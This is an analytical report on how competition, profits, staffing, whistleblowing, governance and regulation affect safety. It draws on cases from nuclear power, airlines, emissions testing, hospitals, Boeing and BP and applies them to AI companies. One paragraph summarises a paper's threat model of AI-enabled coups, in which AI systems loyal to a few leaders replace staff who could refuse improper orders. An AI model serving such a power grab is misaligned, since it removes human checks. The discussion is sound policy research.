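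*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, to separate the effect of the sale from safety changes across the whole industry. For example, if malfunctions had fallen from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, the sale would account for 2 of the 4 fewer malfunctions at the sold reactors.

Safety improved on all four measures that Hausman describes: unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. In an earlier summary, Hausman (2013) reported more cautiously that safety had not clearly changed on every measure but had improved substantially for a given amount of electricity.

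That qualification matters because the sold reactors ran for more of the year. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised operating performance by 10 percent, mainly because shutdowns became shorter. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year, or roughly $50 million for each reactor sold. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and confirmed that the sales raised output.

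The new owners had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. Fuel is a small part of a nuclear plant's costs, and most of the rest continue when the plant stops. Picker (2011) reports in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* that each extra hour of operation brings a typical plant about $120,000 in profit. A 30-day shutdown therefore costs about $86 million. If better maintenance costs $1 million and lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 2 percentage points, it saves the owner $1.7 million on average. A utility that could pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers would save much less.

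The safety improvement is less certain than the increase in output. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study malfunctions that led to emergency shutdowns. With these corrections, the estimated effect of the sales was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019) published a reply. A cautious reading is that selling the reactors did not make them measurably more dangerous and may have made them somewhat safer.

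None of this evidence directly measures the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of disaster, and explains that owners' incentive to keep plants safe depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe ones. An owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip some repairs because the plant has little future profit to protect.

Owners also have only a weak incentive to limit harm outside the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* reports that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, US owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators to keep reactor cores cool, but nothing on filters to limit the consequences of a meltdown. A pump can save the owner's reactor as well as protect the neighbours, while a filter helps only the neighbours because the reactor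 is already lost. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, but its account is consistent with the owners' financial incentives. An AI company has a similar reason to prevent failures that interrupt its own service, and much less reason to pay for measures that help outsiders after a failure.

The sales are weak evidence about market power because the three largest companies, which came to control a third of US nuclear capacity, still competed with coal and gas plants to sell electricity. The more important change was that the owner, instead of its customers, now paid for a shutdown.

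### Airline profits and later accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines have more accidents after a bad financial year. The study covered 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking financial losses caused by an accident for a cause of that accident.

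In the main analysis, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. It is therefore hard to attribute to some airlines having good managers who deliver both profits and safety, unless airlines kept changing managers.

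The effect depended on the size of the airline. The table shows what followed when an airline's margin was 5 percentage points higher, using estimates from comparisons within each airline. An incident is a hazardous event, such as a near collision, that causes no serious injury or damage.

| Airline's yearly departures | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
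| 75,000 to 225,000 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 3% fewer (could be chance) | 4% more |

The accident figures are too imprecise to prove that size made a difference, but the incident figures show a clear difference by size. Incident figures can mislead, though, because a careful airline may report more of its near misses. Rose suggests that the largest airlines could borrow more easily in a bad year, or that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), watched them more closely. Even the "small" airlines in the study were large for an industry that also included many regional and commuter lines.

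Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the airlines were safest when profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. An airline just short of its goal can reach it with a small saving on maintenance or training, while one far behind cannot. Caskey and Ozel similarly found in 2017 that workplace injuries were more common at firms that only just met or beat stock analysts' profit forecasts.

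Airline deregulation gives some evidence on how protection from rivals, as distinct from profit, affects safety. After 1978 the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, and new airlines entered the market. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the change, after accounting for other conditions. Competition could still reduce safety by lowering profits, but it did not visibly do so here. Airlines also did not openly compete to be the safest, which Savage, a transport economist, attributes to market failures that leave the mainstream airlines with much the same level of safety.

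### Money for safety and the cost of slowing down

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that injury rates rose when firms had more debt or an unexpected drop in cash flow, and fell after an unexpected gain. Firms with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so cutting safety did not pay in the long run. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that firms might do it anyway because the costs of an injury, such as difficulty keeping staff and possible lawsuits, come later, while debt payments are due every quarter.

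Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains more power over the business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees rose after such breaches, and attributes the increase to this pressure.

These findings are about firms that are short of money, which can happen whether a firm has many rivals or few. A monopoly with heavy debts can be short of cash, and a company facing strong competition can have plenty because investors expect it to win. Anthropic's large reserves make a shortage unlikely for now. A 50-person firm that pays most of its revenue to a model supplier is much more like the indebted firms in the injury studies.

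More money can also come with a stronger reason to hurry. Suppose a mine earns $10,000 an hour after running costs and stops for ten hours a month for safety checks. The checks cost it $100,000 a month in lost profit. If the price of metal rises and the mine earns $20,000 an hour, it can more easily afford the checks, but they now cost $200,000 a month.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in US metal mines. World prices change for reasons unrelated to how carefully any one mine operates. When prices rose, injury rates and safety violations increased substantially. When mines received extra cash but the value of their production stayed the same, injuries fell. Higher prices made mines less safe because the higher cost of lost production outweighed the benefit of the extra money.

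The mining case is probably the closest match to an AI company with a boom in revenue. A gift of $1 billion would make long tests easier to pay for. But if the company earns the extra $1 billion because customers urgently want its next model, each week of testing also costs more. The comparison is limited because workers bear most of the harm in a mine and can demand higher pay for dangerous work. People outside an AI company usually have no such bargaining power.

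### Customers who want to pass the test

Competition pushes companies to provide what their customers want, so it can reduce safety when customers want less of it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in New York State, where private garages test cars for excessive pollution. The car's owner wants it to pass, but a dirty car that passes pollutes the air everyone breathes.

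New York State fixes the price of a vehicle test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed them. A driver's loyalty is worth far more to a garage than the test fee, because a regular customer can spend over $2,000 a year on repairs and servicing.

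Bennett and colleagues analysed all 28 million computer-based tests of ordinary petrol cars from 2007 to 2010, at 11,423 garages. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the area and the car's make, model, age and mileage. One more nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so the lower figure means about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Each additional rival had a small effect, but leniency kept rising until a garage had about six.

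Several further comparisons point to cheating instead of some other difference between crowded and quiet areas:

- Garages that tested only their owners' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- Extra rivals had almost no effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
- The effect was clear for cars built before 2001 and almost absent for newer ones. The rules allowed older cars to take the test with two of their self-checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, which made the older cars easier to pass dishonestly.

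The difference between older and newer cars is encouraging for regulators, because the same garages, with the same rivals and customers, barely responded to competition when the test was harder to manipulate. An AI test that a developer can pass by choosing favourable settings would be much more vulnerable to commercial pressure than one with a fixed procedure.

New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had to win customers and could not offer a cheaper test. They also had less to lose, since 40 percent of them closed within a year and another 34 percent in the second year. This fits the franchise value argument from banking.

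In 2010 the state carried out almost 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for each garage. It withdrew 66 licences and suspended 109. A garage thus had a roughly 1 or 2 percent chance a year of losing its licence at least temporarily, which evidently did not stop the cheating.

Research on a wider range of firms is more favourable to competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Firms that broke the rules did worse in their markets afterwards, but only when they faced such pressure. Competition can either deter or encourage misconduct because customers who object to it can punish it only if they can switch to another seller, while customers who benefit from it can switch to sellers who offer it. Thanassoulis (2022) adds theoretical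 exceptions. For example, having many small competitors need not lead to misconduct if they respond to newcomers by specialising.

AI companies have both kinds of customers. A hospital that buys an AI system wants accurate answers, while some users want a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests. Outside safety testers that AI developers choose and pay also resemble the garages. If several testers compete for that work, a developer may prefer the one most likely to approve its model.

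### Hospitals with fixed prices

Competition should work better among hospitals than in emissions testing, because patients want to survive. Kessler and McClellan tested this in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), using data on elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. An excellent hospital may attract most of the patients in its area, which would make a concentrated market look good for health. To avoid this problem, they measured competition by where patients would be expected to go given their distance from each hospital, instead of where they went.

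The benefits of hospital competition were mixed in the 1980s. By 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter. Competition also lowered hospital costs in the 1990s.

*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper, Seiler and Van Reenen, 2015) estimates how competition affects English public hospitals, using differences in the number of hospitals that arose from politics. Governments are reluctant to close a hospital in a district where they might narrowly lose the next election, so these districts tend to keep more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are run. One extra rival improved a hospital's score in a survey of management practices by about 0.4 standard deviations, and hospitals with more rivals had higher survival rates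 after heart attacks.

Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to a nearby hospital, so few of these patients choose where to go. Their survival is useful evidence because it reflects the general quality of care, which other patients and their doctors can consider when choosing a hospital.

Fixed prices help to explain these results. Suppose the government pays a hospital $10,000 for a treatment that costs $8,000. A new safety programme costs $300,000 a year:

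| Situation | Extra patients | Profit on each | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals nearby, fixed price | 200 | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| No rivals nearby, fixed price | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Rivals nearby, price falls to $8,500 | 200 | $500 | $100,000 |
| Rivals nearby, fixed price, nobody can see quality | 0 | $2,000 | $0 |

The programme pays for itself only in the first case. In that case, the hospital can win patients from its rivals, the fixed price makes each patient worth winning, and visible results attract them. A price that covered whatever the hospital spent would not have the same effect, because the hospital would gain little from being efficient. The old rules for nuclear utilities had this weakness.

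England had earlier tried hospital competition with negotiated prices, in the 1990s. Public bodies bought care from hospitals and could see prices and waiting times, but death rates were not published. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but more deaths after heart attacks. These hospitals apparently reduced waiting times, which buyers could compare, while spending less on aspects of care that buyers could not see.

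The 1990s reform may be the more relevant of the two English cases for AI companies, because customers can easily compare price, speed and scores on standard tests of ability but can hardly judge whether a developer looked carefully for dangerous behaviour.

### Haste between two aircraft makers

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the main competitor to Boeing's 737. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but nine months later it committed to an updated 737, the MAX, which it could deliver sooner. Two MAX jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

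In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transport committee identified financial pressure to compete with the new Airbus as one of the main causes. Their final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), described Boeing's efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing production.

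Boeing's customers added to this pressure. Airlines save money if pilots who already fly the 737 can switch to the new version without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required such training, so it had a large financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The committee's staff also found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds.

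The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and in January 2020 Boeing expected the total cost to exceed $18 billion. In 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, including $1.77 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the families of the dead. Boeing had a great deal of future profit to protect, but it still took the risk, perhaps because its managers did not think a disaster was likely.

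The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that dangerous haste can occur in a market with only two producers, even with a specialised regulator and an enormous penalty for failure. One case cannot show that two producers are more reckless than six, or how often rivalry leads to such haste. Investigators examined the MAX so closely because it crashed, and nobody produces a comparable report on each hurried aircraft that turned out to be safe. The official findings also include faulty technical assumptions, concealment and weak oversight, so rivalry alone does not explain the crashes.

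### Which conditions made the difference

The table compares the cases by who could see the hazard, who bore the harm, who set the price and what an inspector could do.

| Case | Who could see the hazard | Who bore most of the harm | Who set the price | Inspector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold US reactors | Owner and regulator | Owner for a shutdown, neighbours for a meltdown | Market | Could close the plant | Safety no worse, perhaps better |
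| US metal mines when prices rose | Managers and workers | Workers | World market | Enforced safety rules | More injuries |
| New York emissions tests | The garage | The public | State | Frequent audits, few lost licences | More leniency with more rivals |
| Medicare heart attack patients in the 1990s | Doctors and, in part, patients | Patients | Government | Limited role in the study | Fewer deaths with more rivals |
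| English hospitals in the 1990s | The hospital | Patients | Negotiation | No published death rates | More deaths with more rivals |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Some Boeing staff | Passengers and crew | Negotiation | Delegated much of the work | Two crashes |

More competition improved safety where the people choosing a supplier wanted safety and had some way to recognise it, but reduced safety where they could not see the hazard or where it harmed someone else. These conditions explain the results better than the number of rivals does. Competition was associated with fewer deaths in one group of hospitals and more in another, and Boeing had only one major rival.

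Hospitals already tended to compete on care, and vehicle inspection garages on leniency. Fixed prices strengthened both tendencies. A government that fixed the price of AI services would therefore improve safety only if customers could recognise a safer service and wanted one.

Inspectors mattered most when a failure was certain to cost the company money. A reactor owner loses about $2.9 million for each day that the regulator keeps a plant closed. By contrast, New York's garages were inspected often but were unlikely to lose their licences, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on its aircraft. Inspection also works better when a test is hard to manipulate, as it was for the newer cars.

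These conditions fit six cases that researchers studied for other reasons, so they are a hypothesis rather than an established rule. If they hold for AI, competition should make systems more accurate and reliable, because customers notice when a model gives a wrong answer or fails to finish a task. It should do much less to prevent fraud, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Customers can rarely see those hazards in advance, much of the harm would fall on other people, and few governments have an inspector who can stop an AI company from operating.

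## Evidence on what a small workforce does to safety

Where governments have no inspector, a company's own staff do most of the checking. The size of that staff matters less if people don't have to do the checking.

### Replacing safety staff with computing

A company with few employees could still do a lot of safety work if AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, did most of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how far agents had taken over the company's research. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may have come from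 researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is about half of what Anthropic spends on the average employee in a year. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which would reduce a team of ten to six. That answer probably reflects how much the team could produce, not how carefully six people could check the work.

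Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Watching a training run resembles some safety work, such as watching for misuse, so agents may already do parts of that work cheaply.

The saving also depends on what it costs to check an agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $200 an hour, or $600. An agent's attempt costs $50, and a person redoes the task if the attempt fails. For a capability task, such as making a program run faster, an automatic test might cost $30. For a safety task, such as deciding whether a model deceived its testers, an expert might need to spend $300 of time on the records. The average cost of the task is then:

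attempt + check + (1 − success rate) × $600

| Agent's success rate | Task with an automatic test | Task that an expert must check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $530 | $800 |
| 46% | $404 | $674 |
| 79% | $206 | $476 |

At a success rate of 46 percent, the agent cuts the cost of the capability task by a third but makes the safety task 12 percent more expensive. It saves money on the safety task only if it succeeds more than 58 percent of the time.

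OpenAI's mathematical work shows how much checking AI-generated results can require. The company released a set of these results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reported. Mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is correct, and computers can check many proofs. But researchers have no equally decisive test of whether a model will behave safely in use.

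Automation should therefore lower the cost of routine safety tests, such as trying thousands of known attacks on a safeguard, about as much as it lowers the cost of capability work. It will probably lower the cost of open-ended investigation less. This is an inference from the nature of the tasks, and OpenAI's success rates are not conclusive evidence either way.

METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If safety research had not sped up, the safety team would need to be almost twice as large to spend the same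 time on each advance.

### Too few people for the work

High revenue per employee does not mean that employees are overworked. If a company doubles its prices and keeps its customers, revenue per employee doubles but workloads stay the same. If it releases twice as many models with the same safety team, the team has half as much time for each model, even if the new models earn nothing. Studies of understaffing compare staff with workload, so they apply to an AI company only if its work has outgrown its workforce.

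One of the best-documented cases is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. Workers were restarting part of the refinery when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that a single operator was controlling three units from a computer screen. BP had calculated that this took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift during normal operation, and the restart added to that work.

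The investigators cite a study in which workload more than doubled under abnormal conditions. If one of the three units normally took 3.5 of the operator's 10.5 hours of work, doubling its workload would have left the operator with 14 hours of work to do in 12.

Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 called for a second operator during startups, and an experienced supervisor raised the issue again five months before the explosion. But BP had cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25 percent in 1999 and merged two operators' jobs into one. A 1994 study for the previous owner, Amoco, had estimated that cutting headcount by 31 percent at Texas City and another refinery would save $42 million to $61 million, though crews of that size would have had nobody spare for busy periods.

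The operator on duty had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. Liquid flowed into the tower for three hours without any being let out. Shortly before the explosion, a faulty gauge showed the level at about 8 feet and falling, when it was actually 158 feet.

Better staffing might not have prevented the explosion, because a second operator would have seen the same faulty gauge. An alarm also failed, and the screen that showed liquid entering did not show how much was leaving. All of the dead were in or near trailers as close as 121 feet to the equipment that released the liquid, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP had only one person at the controls, even though the company as a whole was very profitable and had about 100,000 employees.

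Releasing a new AI model is like starting up a refinery, because unfamiliar problems arrive faster than usual. A safety team that can only just keep up in an ordinary month will be understaffed during a release, however much the company earns.

Research on US nursing homes comes closer to measuring cause and effect. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied homes bought by private-equity funds, which usually borrow much of the purchase price and plan to resell within a few years. These homes attracted healthier patients, so a simple comparison would hide any harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance between patients and the nearest homes, since people tend to choose a nearby home for reasons unrelated to who owns it.

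A study of nursing homes found that private-equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay Medicare patients by about 11 percent. Nurse staffing fell, and an earlier version of the paper estimated that frontline nursing assistants worked about 3 percent fewer hours. The new owners changed other things too, including how well the homes complied with care standards, so lower staffing probably explains only part of the increase in deaths.

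An AI company has less reason to cut staff than a nursing home does. Pay is a large part of a nursing home's costs, but Anthropic spends far more on computing than on staff, so dismissing a few dozen safety researchers would save it very little. A more likely danger is that the work grows faster than the company can hire. Anthropic's revenue, for example, has grown much faster than its workforce since 2023. Safety work such as testing a new model does not grow with the number of customers, but work such as investigating reports of misuse does, and the staff doing it must rely on automation or leave more cases unexamined.

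### Employees who can refuse or report

Employees are one of the main ways outsiders learn of misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the financial markets regulator 7 percent.

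Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In healthcare, where a US law lets people who report fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. They also took a serious risk, since in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

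Fraud is an imperfect comparison for AI safety because it is illegal and investigators can usually prove it from documents. Shortening a test may be dangerous but legal, and an employee who reports it gets no reward.

A company with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. If everyone who knows about a problem has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is 98 percent when 200 people know, 64 percent when 50 know and 10 percent when five know. This chance depends on how many people know, not on total headcount. A company of 100,000 can confine a project to five people, although this is easier when AI agents do most of the work.

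Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power in a company or a country. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and staff to carry out their orders, and these people could refuse. AI systems loyal to the leaders could replace these people. The same reasoning applies to less dramatic orders, such as releasing a model before testers have finished. Developers could train AI systems to refuse improper orders or report them, but the leaders this would restrain may also control the training. The argument is a forecast, and no one has tested it directly yet.

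### When staff are hard to replace

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how much power scarce specialists can have. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left.

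The letter is strong evidence that a small, united workforce can overturn a decision by a company's leaders, but much weaker evidence about safety. The directors belonged to a non-profit whose duty was to humanity rather than investors, but they did not publicly give safety as the reason for the dismissal. The staff used their power to remove a check on the chief executive, but might use it differently in another dispute.

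The employees also had a financial interest in the outcome. A planned sale of their shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt during the crisis. An employee with $5 million in shares loses $100,000 if an objection delays a release and lowers the share price by 2 percent. The employee could lose more if the company dismisses them before they have received all their promised shares.

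In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies misstating their accounts gave ordinary employees more stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) than comparable companies did. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. The study is observational, and managers who grant more options may differ in other ways, but the result fits the incentive that options give employees to stay quiet. Wealth can also make it easier to speak up, because someone who has already sold several million dollars of shares can afford to resign.

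OpenAI's departure agreements once let it threaten to take back shares from former employees who criticised the company. It dropped the terms in May 2024 after press reports.

Some staff do speak openly. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The statement asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. But Anthropic's chief executive had published a similar call that month, so Anthropic's employees, at least, took little risk by signing.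 Neither example shows how safe it is to oppose an employer's decision about a particular product.

### What the law protects

California has protected safety staff at frontier developers since January 2026, under a law known as SB 53. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of the law. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

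These protections are narrow. SB 53 does not give an engineer who comes across a danger during other work the same protection as the safety team, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53's list of people who may receive a report does not include journalists or independent research groups.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the list matters. In October 2026 news broke that the company had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They denied mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their open letter, in which they warned that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI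 replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements which side is right, but remaining staff can become more cautious without knowing that. Dent (2026) reports this "chilling" effect in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Losing three people also removes a noticeable part of a small team's expertise.

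Outside evaluators could do some of what dissenting employees do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. They do not own the company's shares or depend on it for promotion, though the company still decides whether to let them in. Even when evaluators have access, the public may not learn what they saw, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's assessment show.

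### Who has the final vote

When staff and managers disagree about a risk, the outcome depends on who controls the board. At Anthropic, the founders' single share outvotes all the others on most matters, so investors cannot force the founders to speed up releases or slow them down.

The trust, which elects most of the directors, is the main check on the founders. Anthropic has also created Class E shares for employees other than the founders. These shares bring no income and carry votes only on limited matters. They still matter because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz explains in a reading of the filing. Once enough founders have left, the trust will run the company.

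The employees could therefore have the deciding vote in some disputes between the founders and the trust. They might protect a cautious decision by refusing to side with the founders. But they receive much of their pay in ordinary shares, while the trustees have no financial stake. The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that staff may side with a popular chief executive against a board that delays the company's growth. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust would act mainly on safety, and describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

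Anthropic became a public company only in November 2026, so there is no record of how this arrangement works in a serious dispute. The arrangement also has little to do with the size of the workforce, since seven founders could hold the same share in a company with 50,000 employees.

### Whether a small company escapes the rules

Many laws ease the burden on small companies, and some define "small" partly by headcount. An AI company with 200 employees and $1 billion in revenue is a useful test of such definitions because it is small by headcount but large by revenue.

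The European Union's AI Act gives small and medium-sized companies simpler paperwork, easier access to supervised test programmes and lower maximum fines for many breaches. Under the EU's standard definition, such a company has fewer than 250 staff and either a yearly turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The company in the example has few enough staff but far exceeds the turnover limit, so it qualifies only if its balance sheet, the total value of what it owns and is owed, is within the €43 million limit.

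If its customers pay a month after receiving their bills, they owe it about $83 million at any time, which already exceeds the €43 million limit. A company that collects payment immediately, rents its computers and pays out its profits might stay below that limit and still count as small. A growing company normally loses small status only after exceeding the limits for two accounting years in a row, so one that jumped from €30 million to €900 million in a single year might still qualify.

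For many breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. At a turnover of €900 million, the maximum would be €15 million for a small or medium-sized company and €27 million for any other.

The Act's main rules for the most powerful models still apply to a company that qualifies for this relief, because they depend on the computing used in training and not on the number of employees. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

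California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, regardless of headcount. Such a developer must publish basic safety information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

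New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that test with California's two thresholds. The law takes effect in 2027.

| Rule | What it measures | The company trains its own model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The company builds on another developer's model |
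|---|---|---|---|
| EU relief for small companies | Staff, and either turnover or balance sheet | Very unlikely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Computing | Apply | Usually do not apply |
| SB 53, basic duties | Computing | Apply | Usually do not apply |
| SB 53, full duties | Computing and last year's revenue | Apply | Usually do not apply |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Computing and last year's revenue | Applies | Usually does not apply |

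The table assumes that the company also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. If its revenue had risen from $300 million to $1 billion, it would have only the basic duties in California until the next calendar year. That delay matters because an AI company's revenue can triple in a year.

A small workforce therefore does not exempt a company from SB 53 if it trains a frontier model. The law leaves a larger gap for companies that build on another company's model. A 200-person firm could earn $1 billion from an AI agent that controls its customers' computers and have no duties under SB 53, because another company trained the model. It is less clear whether a firm that adapts a very large open-weight model would also have no duties, since SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes.

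## Evidence from agreements among a few dominant companies

AI companies can promise each other to be careful even when no safety law covers them, and such promises are easier to make and check when there are few rivals. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The chief executives of five companies can agree to test their models for longer, but they can also agree that none of them will test more than the others.

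### Why a small group can keep an agreement

Economists usually study this problem through price cartels. Suppose five companies agree to hold back and split a profit of $10 billion a year equally. One of them could secretly break the agreement and take the whole profit until the others notice, then earn nothing. If the companies discount future profits at 10 percent a year, cheating pays only if the others take more than about 2.2 years to notice. With two companies the threshold is 6.9 years, and with thirty it is four months.

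The example assumes that the other companies can punish one that cheats. In a winner-take-most market, an AI company that secretly trained a better model might keep its lead after its rivals found out, so cheating could be profitable even if they noticed quickly.

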